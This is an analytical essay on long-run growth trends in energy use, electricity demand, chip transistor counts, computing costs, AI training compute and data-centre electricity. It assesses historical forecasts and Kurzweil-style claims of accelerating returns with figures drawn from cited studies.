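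U.S. electricity generation grew by an average of 2.7 percent a year from 1973 to 2000, when it reached 3,800 terawatt-hours. If it had grown by 7 percent a year, it would have reached 11,600. Generation was about 4,160 terawatt-hours in 2007 and 4,130 in 2019, so it had stopped growing even though the population rose by about 9 percent over those years. If the 7 percent trend had held until 2025, the United States would have generated more than twice as much electricity that year as the whole world actually used.

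### Forecasts for the year 2000

Energy forecasters often ended their projections in 2000 because it was a round number, which makes their work easy to check. Craig and colleagues compared dozens of forecasts of total American energy use in that year with the actual figure, 103 exajoules, and found that almost all were too high.

| Forecast | Predicted use in 2000 (exajoules) | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
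| Resources for the Future, 1963 | 141 | 37% |
| Dupree and West, last official forecast before the embargo | 201 | 95% |
| Dupree's revision, 1975 | 172 | 67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | 168 | 63% |

Dupree and West assumed growth of 3.6 percent a year, close to the rate of the previous two decades. The actual rate was a little over 1 percent. Over 28 years, the difference of about two and a half percentage points made their forecast about twice actual energy use.

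Hudson and Jorgenson had the advantage of writing after the embargo. They assumed that oil would cost roughly $25 a barrel and electricity about 6 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2000 dollars, close to what Americans paid that year. Their model still overestimated energy use by more than 60 percent. Later researchers found that models of this type match actual consumption only when given prices several times higher than the real ones. The models did not allow for new, more efficient technology to emerge in response to events.

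Some forecasts looked accurate because their errors cancelled out. Resources for the Future, a research institute, predicted 1980 energy use almost exactly because it had set growth too low for the 1960s and too high for the 1970s. Palmer Putnam's world forecast from the 1950s had a similar flaw. His "maximum plausible" demand for 2000 was about 460 exajoules, not far above the actual figure. But he assumed that use per person would grow by about 3 percent a year and that population would reach at most 6 billion by 2050, a number the world passed around 1999. His maximum for 2050 was about 2,800 exajoules, which would require energy use to grow by 6 percent a year from 2025.

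The physicist Amory Lovins argued in the 1970s that efficiency could hold energy use down, and his scenario came closest to the American total for 2000, matching it almost exactly. But it wrongly showed energy use falling by then, when it was rising by 1.7 percent a year, and renewable sources providing 26 percent of supply, when they provided 7 percent. Craig and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly 200 energy experts graded the studies of the period. Those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave Lovins's study an E for quality, the lowest mark, while those who favoured conservation gave it an A−. The grades followed the experts' policy preferences and were little help in identifying the accurate forecast.

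### Was the slowdown a policy failure?

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist and futurist, thinks the earlier growth in energy use should have continued. In *From Where is my Flying Car, chapter 3* (2021), an excerpt from his book with added commentary, he describes a "Henry Adams Curve" in which usable energy grew about 7 percent a year from the first steam engines three hundred years ago to the 1970s. He attributes 3 percent to population growth, 2 percent to efficiency and 2 percent to energy use per person. In the 1970s, energy use per person stopped growing in the United States.

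Hall blames politics and culture. In passages that *Elois Ate Your Flying Car* quotes, he writes that the nuclear industry's costs rose tenfold, that the authorities banned supersonic flight, and that environmentalism became an "unofficial state church". *The Anti-Promethean Backlash* (2022) uses his chart to argue more broadly that rich democracies gave up capabilities they already had, including flying to the Moon.

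The trend on that chart looks steady partly because of how Hall drew it. *The Gee-Whiz Energy Graph* (2022) points out that the chart's vertical axis starts at 2 kilowatts per person instead of zero, and that the smooth curve is a 2 percent exponential with 2.5 kilowatts added. With all fuels included, American energy use per person stayed near 4 kilowatts for most of the nineteenth century. It grew an average of 1.4 percent a year from 1897 to 1973, reached 12 kilowatts in 1979 and has since drifted down to about 10.

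Hall argues that firewood should not count, because it did no mechanical work and heated houses badly. Excluding it is reasonable, but the trend is still not steady. Without wood and other biomass, energy use in the United States and Canada grew by 7.3 percent a year from 1850 to 1910 and by 2.8 percent a year from 1910 to 1970. The larger slowdown came around 1910, some sixty years before the policies Hall blames.

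Western Europe's record seems to count against the nuclear part of his argument. Growth in its energy use fell from 5.1 percent a year in the 1960s to 1.6 percent in the 1970s and 0.2 percent in the 1980s, a steeper fall than North America's. Yet its supply of nuclear and hydroelectric power more than tripled between 1970 and 1990. If a shortage of reactors had been the main cause of the slowdown, growth should have slowed less in western Europe than in North America.

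The oil shocks hit both regions at once, so price explains the timing better. Price cannot be the whole explanation, because Hudson and Jorgenson had the right prices and still predicted far too much demand. Their error suggests that efficiency also played a part. American energy use rose in step with economic output for decades before 1973, but not afterward. According to Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*, world energy use has grown sixfold and the world economy fourteenfold since the *Statistical Review of World Energy* first appeared in the 1950s, so each unit of output now takes less than half as much energy.

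Some uses of energy also reached a natural limit. Air conditioning spread through homes in California's Sacramento valley in the 1960s, and by the late 1970s nearly every household had it. The state's energy commission reasoned that people who already had an air conditioner would not buy many more, and correctly predicted that growth in electricity demand would slow. Electricity use for home cooling hardly changed between 1975 and 1999. The prediction could have been wrong if people had moved to much larger houses or kept them much colder.

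None of this rules out Hall's counterfactual, in which cheap nuclear power might have led people to use far more energy. The historical record can't show what they would have done with it. Policy also contributed to the slowdown, though Hall and his critics would describe its role differently. California turned its analysis into efficiency standards, which the federal government later adopted, and utilities cancelled power stations as a result. Hall sees flat energy use as a sign of stagnation, but it can also reflect improvements such as refrigerators that keep food just as cold on less electricity.

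### The present upturn

Electricity use is now growing more than twice as fast as total energy use. World electricity demand rose by 3 percent in 2025. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts growth of 3.6 percent in 2026 and 3.8 percent in 2027, which would take demand from 28,600 terawatt-hours to 30,700. The agency expects this growth despite a crisis in the Middle East that has temporarily removed nearly a fifth of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas. It attributes the growth to industry, household appliances, electric vehicles, air conditioning and data centres. American demand, which was flat for a long time, should rise by close to 2 percent in 2026.

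Two or three years of rising rates are far too few to establish superexponential growth. Growth averaged 2.8 percent over the past decade, so the forecasts are only about one percentage point above that average. Weather also explains a good part of the change. An early monsoon held India's growth to 1.6 percent in 2025, and the IEA expects 7 percent in 2026. India uses 6 or 7 percent of the world's electricity, so its rebound accounts for about half of the rise from 3 to 3.6 percent. Even at 3.8 percent, demand would take almost 19 years to double, nearly twice the doubling time American utilities were used to before 1973.

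### The total and its parts

The world's total energy use has not gone through anything like a sudden transition since 1800. Its fastest sustained growth was in the two decades after 1950, when it doubled in 16 years. The shares of individual fuels changed much faster. Coal went from 6 percent of North America's energy in 1850 to 64 percent in 1900. In western Europe, oil went from 12 percent in 1950 to 60 percent in 1973. Oil became dominant there so quickly because its use grew by about 13 percent a year between 1950 and 1970, while total energy use grew by about 4.6 percent.

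People usually added new fuels to the old ones instead of replacing them. The world burned more than three times as much wood and other biomass in 2000 as in 1800, and it used more coal in 2025 than ever before. The kind of machine people used changed abruptly, and with it the work they did. American farms lost two-thirds of their horses and mules between 1920 and 1950, while world energy use grew by only 1.4 percent a year. North American oil use grew by 5.7 percent a year in the same period, but even that rate gives little indication of how quickly petrol engines were replacing horses.

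Utilities had seventy years to learn how to build for rising demand, but the slowdown was sudden. When the growth rate fell by more than half in 1973, they had a decade's worth of plants on order.

Adams's life suggests that total energy use is a poor guide to how fast the world is changing. By his account, four things once thought impossible had become real before he turned six: railways, ocean-crossing steamships, the telegraph and the daguerreotype (an early kind of photograph). That was in the early 1840s, when coal supplied less than a tenth of the world's energy and total energy use was growing by about 1 percent a year.

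## What happened to Moore's law?

Moore's law has lasted far longer than Henry Adams's coal law, which was failing within a few years of his writing it down. According to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, the first logic chip, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors (tiny electrical switches), and the Pentium 4 of November 2000 had 42 million. The number of transistors therefore grew by 40 percent a year for 29 years, doubling about every two years. The book gives the rate as 34 percent because it uses the continuous rate. World energy use grew by only 4.5 percent a year, even in its post-war boom.

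The number of transistors matters little to computer users, who care about speed and price. For about thirty years transistor counts, speed and computing per dollar all rose quickly, and people used "Moore's law" loosely for all three. Felten's doubling time of 18 months, for example, is a figure for speed that comes from Moore's colleague David House. The three trends diverged around 2005.

### Moore's two predictions

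Moore's law began as a claim about manufacturing costs. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained that adding components to a simple chip makes each one cheaper, because they share the same silicon and packaging. But beyond a certain number, so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, saw no reason for this to change for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975.

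Moore had very little data. The Computer History Museum's *1965* describes a line through five points, covering 1959 to 1964. He estimated only about 1,000 components for 1970, whereas yearly doubling from 50 would have given 1,600. The number would then have had to rise 65-fold in the next five years.

Complexity did roughly double every year until 1975. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, then split the growth since 1959 into its causes:

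20 (larger chips) × 32 (finer lines) × 100 (cleverer design) ≈ 65,000

Cleverer design, which wasted less of the surface on wiring and gaps between components, had contributed most. But the best memory chip of 1975 was already so tightly packed that Moore expected at most another fourfold gain from design. He thought the other two trends could continue. On their own, they had multiplied complexity by 640 in sixteen years, doubling it every 1.7 years. Moore, who had by then co-founded Intel, suggested the pace might slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

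This was a better way to forecast than drawing a line through five points, because it was based on which parts of the trend could last. Slowing the doubling from every year to every two years also made a large difference. Over the 25 years to 2000, the count would have multiplied by about 5,800 instead of 33 million. Mollick (2006) found it curious that people had praised the law as "the only stable ruler" for companies to rely on, given its actual record.

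### Why smaller transistors were also faster

A chip with twice as many transistors might be expected to give off twice as much heat. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed how engineers could avoid this. If they reduced the voltage in proportion to the size of the transistors, each square millimetre would use the same power as before. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) sets out the calculation. The power that a chip uses when its gates (small groups of transistors) switch on and off is

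power per area = gates per area × capacitance per gate × clock rate × voltage²

Capacitance measures how much charge a gate and its wires need at a given voltage, and the clock rate is the number of steps the chip takes per second. Now divide every length and the voltage by a factor κ. There is room for κ² times as many gates. Each has 1/κ the capacitance and can switch κ times as fast, and the square of the voltage falls to 1/κ² of its old value:

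κ² × (1/κ) × κ × (1/κ²) = 1

κ was typically about 1.4 from one generation of chips to the next, so engineers got twice as many gates running 40 percent faster, or about 2.7 times as much computing from the same area, with no extra heat. Moore had seen part of this in 1965. He asked whether anyone could remove the heat from tens of thousands of components on one chip, and answered that a smaller circuit can run faster at the same power per unit area.

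### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Dennard scaling depended on lowering the voltage, and by about 2005 the voltage could not go much lower. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the amount depends on its threshold voltage, the voltage needed to turn it on. According to the National Research Council, leakage rises about tenfold each time the threshold drops by 0.1 volts. Thresholds were once around 0.8 volts, where leakage was negligible. Cutting the threshold to 0.4 volts makes leakage 10,000 times as large.

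Dennard, Cai and Kumar reported in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (2006) that the fastest chips, with a supply of 1 to 1.2 volts, had reached the point where lowering the voltages again would increase total power for the same performance, because the extra leakage would outweigh the saving. The insulating layer inside each transistor had also become too thin. It leaks badly when less than seven atoms thick, according to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026).

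With the voltage fixed, the last term in the calculation becomes 1 and the product becomes κ², so power per area doubles with every generation. Chips already ran too hot for that, because designers had for years raised clock rates faster than Dennard's rules allowed, partly by dividing the work into ever smaller steps, and had accepted the extra heat. A Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast as the older i486 would have been if built with the same technology, but it used 23 times as much power. By the early 2000s chips were approaching 130 watts, the most that air cooling can remove.

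Growth in clock speeds then slowed abruptly. Processors on the trend line in *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) ran at 3,200 megahertz in February 2004 and 2,900 in June 2011. Engineers could still shrink transistors, helped by new insulating materials such as hafnium oxide. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* shows that an Intel chip from 2014 had about 11 times as many transistors as one from 2004, but its clock was only marginally faster.

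The table gives growth rates for processor performance from Hennessy and Patterson's standard textbook, as reproduced in Florida State University's *Concepts Introduced in Chapter 1*.

| Period | Growth in performance per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1986 | 22% | 3.5 years |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | over 6 years |
| From 2015 (textbook published 2019) | 3.5% | 20 years |

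If processors had kept getting faster by 52 percent a year, they would have become about 28 times faster between 2003 and 2011, but they became about 5 times faster. The last rate in the table is lower than the growth rate of world energy use between 1950 and 1970.

Chip makers responded by putting several slower processors, called cores, on each chip. How much this helps depends on the program. If a fraction p of the work can be divided among n cores, Amdahl's law gives the gain in speed:

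speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If nine-tenths of a program's work can be divided among cores, the program runs 8.8 times faster on 64 cores than on one, and adding more cores can never make it more than 10 times faster. Programs written for a single core gained much less. Before 2004, people could speed up these programs just by buying a newer computer.

The break resembles the one American utilities faced in 1973, but a fixed threshold caused it, as in Kurzweil's Arpanet example. The heat from chips had risen steadily for years without much consequence, until it reached the limit of what a fan could remove.

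### Two centuries of cheaper calculation

The chips that Moore's law describes came late in a much longer history of computing. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus compared 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the computers of 2006. He set the speed of calculation by hand at 1, which is roughly adding two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplying them in eighty. He then estimated each machine's speed on the same scale and divided its cost by the result.

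Between 1850 and 2006, the cost of a given amount of calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion, after inflation. That averages out to 21 percent more computing per dollar each year, though the growth was very uneven. The best machines before the Second World War were only ten to a hundred times as fast as a person with a pencil. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in a contest in Tokyo, adding fifty numbers in 75 seconds, while the American took 120 seconds.

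Nordhaus's statistical test puts the break in the trend at 1944, when engineers were building the first electronic computers. That is 15 years before the earliest point on Moore's line. The next table converts Nordhaus's rates into ordinary percentages and adds later figures from *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023). The later figures use prices for processors instead of whole computers, so the two halves of the table aren't exactly comparable.

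| Period | Growth in computing per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Late 19th century to 1900–39 | 1% a year | 63 years |
| 1900–39 to 1940s | 5% | 13 years |
| 1940s to 1950s | 48% | 1.8 years |
| 1950s to 1960s | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1960s to 1970s | 36% | 2.2 years |
| 1970s to 1980s | 33% | 2.4 years |
| 1980s to 1990s | 110% | 11 months |
| 1990s to 2000–06 | 83% | 14 months |
| Ordinary processors, 2000–05 | 57% | 1.5 years |
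| Ordinary processors, 2005–15 | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Ordinary processors, 2015–22 | 3% | 21 years |
| Graphics processors, 2006–15 | 39% | 2.1 years |
| Graphics processors, 2015–22 | 21% | 3.7 years |

The early figures are rough. Estimates for some machines before 1945 differ threefold, and Nordhaus used the median device of each period, so the decade-to-decade rates depend on which machines were in his sample. But no plausible error could account for the difference between 1 percent a year and 48 percent. Computing is now the standard example of explosive progress, but it once got cheaper at about the rate Kardashev assumed for the growth of energy use.

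Coyle and Hampton conclude that the fall in computing costs slowed only from the mid-2010s, but their estimates also show an earlier slowdown. For ordinary processors, the rate fell by more than half after 2005, and adding graphics processors in any of the three proportions they tried hardly changes that. The slowdown is easy to miss in their tables, which give rates in base-10 logarithms, so growth of 57 percent appears as 19.5.

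Graphics processors, or GPUs, which were designed to draw video games, did better than ordinary processors because they do many simple calculations at the same time. Drawing a picture and training an AI model both divide easily into parallel pieces, so Amdahl's law limits them less than it limits most programs.

### Does the growth rate itself rise?

Kurzweil explains such records with a general theory, the law of accelerating returns. He argues that people use the products of one stage of technology to create the next, so each advance speeds up later ones. Each technology follows an S-curve, but when it nears its limits a new one takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes and chips from separate transistors. The growth rate should therefore rise over the long run. In his 2001 essay on the law, he put the doubling time of computing per dollar at three years between 1910 and 1950,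 two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by the time he was writing.

Nagy and others made the most direct test in *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), using six long data series on storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which went back to the nineteenth century. They could statistically reject a constant growth rate for all six series, but they could not reject growth with ever shorter doubling times. Kurzweil was therefore right that a simple exponential does not describe the historical record.

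This does not establish Kurzweil's law, however, because a single jump from slow to fast growth also makes a long series superexponential. Nordhaus found something closer to such a jump. His figures show costs falling by a factor of less than four from 1900 to the 1940s, whereas halving every three years from 1910 to 1950 would have cut them about ten-thousandfold. The National Research Council thought it clear that performance had grown exponentially throughout the twentieth century, though it called Kurzweil's exact numbers debatable. Nordhaus's pre-war machines hardly fit even that weaker claim. Garfinkel and Roodman disagree over the same issue in economic history.

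The timing of the test also favoured finding acceleration. Nagy's team used data that other researchers had published in 2006, so the series ended at about the time Dennard scaling did. If the law had held since then, the doubling time for computing per dollar would have fallen well below a year. Instead it has lengthened, even for GPUs. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) suggested that progress in computing power was fastest between about 1990 and 2005, which agrees with the table. Overall, the growth rate rose for a century and then fell, much as the growth rate of world population did around 1968.

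Kurzweil could reply that one technology is near its limits and the next has not yet taken over, and he may be right. But if any slowdown can count as a gap between two technologies, the law cannot be used to predict how long a gap will last or the growth rate for the next decade.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

The transistor count is the steadiest part of the record, but sustaining its growth has taken more and more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom and others compared the growth of transistor density with the effective number of researchers, which they calculated by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Density grew by about 35 percent a year, but by 2014 maintaining that rate took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

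The argument rests on a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If the growth rate stays the same while the number of researchers rises 18-fold, each researcher contributes an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. An 18-fold rise over 43 years means the number of researchers grew by 7 percent a year, doubling every decade, to keep the growth rate constant.

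Sustaining the percentage growth rate in Moore's law took more research effort over time, even though each researcher achieved far more in absolute terms. A doubling in 2014 added hundreds of millions of transistors to a chip, compared with a few thousand in 1971. Someone could argue that the absolute gain is a better measure of a researcher's output, but anyone who extends Moore's law is forecasting the percentage rate.

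The finding is hard to reconcile with accelerating returns. Chip designers have always used the latest computers, which do work that no team could do by hand. If better computers made the next improvement easier overall, the industry should have needed fewer researchers for each doubling. Even with that help, it needed more of them to keep growing at the same rate. This differs from Kremer's model of population, in which more people produced faster growth.

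A smooth exponential can therefore come from two different processes. One continues by itself, like interest on a bank balance. In the other, people keep adding effort to meet a target, as the chip industry did with Moore's law. The graph looks the same in both cases, but the second kind of growth stops when effort can't rise any further. The number of chip researchers can't double every decade forever, so the growth rate will fall unless research becomes more productive or something other than people does it.

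### Chips for AI

Whether Moore's law still holds depends on which chips one counts. By 2018, Intel's processors had about a fifteenth as many transistors as they would have had if the number had doubled every two years. Hennessy and Patterson's textbook, published the next year, refers to the end of Moore's law. But Rubin, an AI chip that Nvidia presented in January 2026, has 336 billion transistors. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 in 1971, so the number has doubled 27 times in 55 years, almost exactly once every two years.

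Rubin keeps to the trend because Nvidia joins two large pieces of silicon in one package. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, had 80 billion transistors on a single piece. Since then, the count per package has doubled about every two years, but the count per piece has taken nearly four years to double. In the terms Moore used in 1975, much of the recent growth comes from larger chips, and less from finer lines.

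The same question arises on a much bigger scale with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute for notable models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At 4.5-fold a year, it doubles every five and a half months, which is much faster than any measure of chips in this history has grown over as long a period.

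Most of the increase has come from spending more money. In another study from 2024, Epoch AI found that the cost of training the most demanding models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The periods differ, so the division is approximate, but it gives

4.5 ≈ 2.4 (more spending) × 1.9 (more computing per dollar)

Because these factors multiply, they are best compared by their logarithms, which attribute nearly 60 percent of the growth to spending. The second factor, 1.9, is well above the GPU trend. Using Epoch AI's data, Coyle and Hampton found that GPUs gained only 21 percent a year in computing per dollar between 2015 and 2022, a factor of 1.2. They measured only arithmetic on 32-bit numbers. AI developers have meanwhile switched to 16-bit and then 8-bit numbers, which newer chips process much faster, and have learned to keep their chips busier. These changes probably explain most of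 the remaining factor of about 1.6.

Those savings cannot continue indefinitely. A number can't be shorter than one bit, and a chip can't be busy more than all the time. Spending has a less definite limit, but at its recent rate of growth it would reach one soon. Epoch AI expected the largest training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. From there, growth of 2.4-fold a year would take the cost of a single run to $73.6 trillion, Roodman's figure for the whole world's output in 2019, in

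ln(73,600) / ln(2.4) ≈ 13 years

Investors would stop long before that. When they stop would depend on revenue from the models, since a developer whose revenue rises as fast as its costs can keep buying chips.

If budgets stopped growing and the one-off savings ran out, training compute would grow only as fast as GPUs improve. At that rate, 21 percent a year, a tenfold increase would take about 12 years, compared with 18 months at 4.5-fold a year.

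## Has more computing meant more energy use?

Training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while the world's total energy use has grown 1 to 2 percent a year. The rates can differ so much partly because computers use only a small share of the world's energy, and partly because each computation takes less energy than it used to.

### Two exponentials that nearly cancel

The energy that computers use is a product of two quantities:

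energy = number of computations × energy per computation

Efficiency is the number of computations per unit of energy, so it rises as the second quantity falls. If computing grows at a yearly rate c and efficiency at a rate f, the growth rate of energy use, g, follows from

1 + g = (1 + c) / (1 + f)

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

ln(1 + g) = ln(1 + c) − ln(1 + f)

The continuous growth rate of energy use is the continuous growth rate of computing minus that of efficiency, so energy use can grow very slowly even when computing and efficiency both grow fast. Anders Sandberg's blog post *Energy requirements of the singularity* has the world's general-purpose computing capacity growing by 58 percent a year and efficiency doubling every 1.57 years, or growing by 55.5 percent a year. Dividing 1.58 by 1.555 gives 1.016, so energy use would grow by 1.6 percent a year.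 Over twenty years, computing would increase about 9,400-fold and the energy it used about 1.4-fold.

The small growth in energy use that remains is very sensitive to the growth rates of both computing and efficiency. If efficiency doubled every 2.6 years instead, and computing still grew by 58 percent a year, energy use would grow by 21 percent a year and double in less than four years. Knowing only how fast computing is growing therefore isn't enough to tell whether its energy use is rising rapidly, flat or falling.

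### Koomey's law and the Landauer limit

The 1.57-year figure comes from *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, by Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011). For each computer, they divided the number of calculations it could do in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour. Efficiency doubled 40 times between ENIAC, the American electronic computer of 1946, and the machines of 2009, an improvement of about a trillionfold. The trend is now called Koomey's law.

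Between 1946 and 1958, when computers still ran on vacuum tubes, their energy efficiency doubled every 1.35 years. Smaller tubes and lower currents made the machines faster and saved power, and less heat made them more reliable. Shrinking transistors later also increased speed and saved power. From 1975 to 2009, the performance of personal computers doubled every 1.50 years and their efficiency every 1.52 years. At those rates, a PC became about 6.7 million times as fast, while its power use at full load rose by less than a quarter. The electricity used by all PCs therefore depended mainly on how many there were, and that number rose from 2 million in 1980 to 1.2 billion in 2008. The increase in PCs overstates the growth in electricity use, because by 2008 a third of them were laptops, which need only a third to a fifth as much power as a desktop.

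Koomey later looked separately at the years after 2000 and reported in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that the doubling time for efficiency had lengthened to 2.6 years, which he attributed to the end of Dennard scaling. This rate applies to computers at full load, but most seldom run that way. Business servers typically approach full load only 5 to 15 percent of the time. Manufacturers could still reduce the power machines wasted while idle, and between 2008 and 2016 efficiency in typical use improved faster than efficiency at full load.

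The minimum of k_B × T × ln 2 joules per bit, which Krauss and Starkman used in their calculation, sets a physical limit to these gains. It is called the Landauer limit and applies whenever a computer erases a bit. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, it comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

According to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Rebooting the IT Revolution* (2015), mainstream systems of the time used about 10⁻¹⁴ joules to switch a bit. That was more than three million times the limit, which left room for nearly 22 doublings in efficiency. At the old pace, computers would reach the limit around 2049, close to Sandberg's estimate of 2048. At the slower pace, they would reach it around 2071. The association thinks that a complete system, including memory and wiring, can't in practice get below about 10⁻¹⁷ joules per bit. That is ten doublings from the 2015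 level, or about 26 years at the slower pace.

A computer that never erased anything could get around the Landauer limit. Engineers call this reversible computing, because the machine could run its steps backwards. Sandberg points out that such a computer would still have to erase its errors. If efficiency stopped improving, f in the formula would be zero, and energy use would grow as fast as computing.

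### Three alarming forecasts

On 31 May 1999 *Forbes* published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", by Peter Huber and Mark Mills. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints it, along with the long argument that followed. Huber and Mills estimated that the internet used 8 percent of American electricity and that computers of all kinds used 13 percent. They thought it reasonable to expect the digital economy to use half of the grid's electricity within a decade.

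They multiplied at least 100 million devices by hundreds or thousands of kilowatt-hours each, and assumed that a typical PC and its accessories needed 1,000 watts. Koomey (2000) reported in *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’* that the measured figure for a PC and monitor was 150 to 200 watts. With better data, he and his colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory cut the estimate for the internet by a factor of eight. They estimated that all office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3 percent of American electricity, including the power needed to manufacture it.

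The forecast was even less plausible than the estimate. For computers to go from using 13 percent of American electricity to using half in ten years, with other uses unchanged, their electricity use would have to grow by 21 percent a year and the national total by 5.7 percent. Koomey cited official figures showing that growth in electricity sales had slowed from 2.6 percent a year between 1985 and 1995 to 2.1 percent after 1995, as the internet was spreading. By 2010 data centres, the buildings that house the internet's servers, used about 2 percent of the country's electricity, according to a slide from NASEO (2026), an association of state energy officials. Data centres are only part of the digital economy, but the whole of it still used far less than half.

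Huber and Mills acknowledged that efficiency was improving but argued that demand was growing faster. Yet they also quoted an industry forecast that, in about a decade, chips would go from 21 million transistors running at 400 megahertz on 90 watts to 1,400 million transistors running at 1,800 megahertz on 175 watts. Multiplying transistors by clock speed gives a 300-fold increase in switching for about twice the power. On that forecast, nearly all the growth in demand would have had to come from an increase in the number of devices.

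In 2015 the Semiconductor Industry Association extended the growth in the world's computing to 2040 and multiplied the number of bit operations by 10⁻¹⁴ joules, the energy each one took at the time. The total was more energy than the world was likely to produce. Power Magazine puts expected production in 2040 at about 8.6 × 10²⁰ joules, enough for 8.6 × 10³⁴ operations. At the association's practical target of 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, the same number of operations would take 240 terawatt-hours, about half of what data centres used in 2025.

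The projection thus assumed that the number of operations would grow for 25 years while the energy used per operation stayed the same. Power Magazine wrote that computing would outgrow the world's generating capacity "at current trends", but the fall in energy used per operation was also a current trend. The association was asking for government money to research more efficient computers, and the calculation does show why they are needed, but it is a poor forecast.

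Andrae and Edler (2015), in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, did allow for better efficiency, but not for enough of it. Their middle scenario for data centres starts from 196 terawatt-hours in 2010 and has internet traffic through the centres growing 76-fold by 2030. Electricity per unit of traffic falls by 10 percent a year until 2021 and by 5 percent a year after that:

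196 × 76 × 0.9¹¹ × 0.95⁹ ≈ 2,950 terawatt-hours

IIR's *Data centres electricity consumption expected to soar by 2030* gives Andrae and Edler's published forecast for data centres in 2030 as 2,967 terawatt-hours, or 7.5 percent of the world's electricity. In their worst case, all communication technology, including televisions and phones, would use 51 percent of the world's electricity, but they thought cost would probably prevent this. Andrae has since lowered his forecasts, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Episode 3 Anders Andrae Huawei Technologies*, but people still quote the old figures out of context.

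### The flat decade

For several years after 2010, data centres did far more work on almost the same amount of electricity. In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) estimated this electricity use by combining data on the number of servers, drives and network devices with data on how much power they use. Koomey, a co-author, gives the main results in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*. Between 2010 and 2018, electricity use rose by 6 percent, from 194 to 205 terawatt-hours. The number of compute instances (roughly, virtual computers running on the servers) rose by 550 percent.

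The number of instances grew by 26.4 percent a year and efficiency by 25.5 percent, so electricity use grew by 0.7 percent a year. Servers and storage drives improved, as Koomey's law would suggest, but operators also ran about five times as many instances on each server, so they needed only 30 percent more servers. *How much energy do data centers really use?* (Masanet and Lei, 2020) reports that most of the work also moved to very large centres with far more efficient cooling.

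Andrae and Edler underestimated how quickly efficiency would improve. Data-centre traffic grew 11-fold in those eight years, so electricity per unit of traffic fell by about 25 percent a year, while even their best case assumed only 15 percent. Traffic is also a poor guide to how much electricity networks use. Mytton explains in *How much energy do data centers use?* that the power a network device draws depends on the number and speed of its ports, so it does not rise in proportion to the data passing through. Figures for energy per unit of traffic also soon go out of date.

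The evidence from the flat decade also has weak points. The 550 percent figure counts instances, or running programs, and the amount of arithmetic in each can vary, so it doesn't measure calculations. Some of the savings were also available only once. An operator can't fill a server that is already full, and the electricity used for cooling can't fall below zero. The team thought that known improvements could absorb one more doubling of demand after 2018, which would take three years at 26 percent annual growth. Masanet warned in Northwestern University's *Data Centers Use Less Energy Than You Think* (2020) of "a possible sharp rise in energy use later this decade".

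### What changed with AI

Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025* reports that American data centres used a steady 60 terawatt-hours or so a year between 2014 and 2016, and that their use began to climb from about 2017. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* reports that worldwide use grew by 12 percent a year from 2017 to 2024. In 2025 it grew by 17 percent, to 485 terawatt-hours, and the IEA expects it to reach about 950 in 2030. Andrae and Edler's middle scenario for 2030 was three times as high as the IEA's figure, but their best case, calculated with the same formula, was about 1,140, which now looks quite close.

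Most of the recent growth came from data centres that specialise in AI, whose electricity use rose by 50 percent in 2025. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) projects that these centres will triple their use by 2030, while conventional centres will increase theirs by 40 percent. For all data centres together to reach 950 terawatt-hours by then, the AI centres must have used roughly 170 in 2025, a little over a third of that year's total. They would then account for about four-fifths of the increase in 2025.

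According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, through better chips and software. No other energy technology has improved so quickly. If energy per task fell tenfold while total energy use rose 1.5-fold, the AI centres must have done about 15 times as much work, measured in tasks of the same kind.

| | Increase in computing | Increase in efficiency | Increase in energy use |
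|---|---|---|---|
| One PC at full load, 1975–2009 | 6.7 million-fold | 5.4 million-fold | 1.2-fold |
| All data centres, 2010–2018 | 6.5-fold | 6.2-fold | 1.06-fold |
| AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 15-fold or more | tenfold or more | 1.5-fold |

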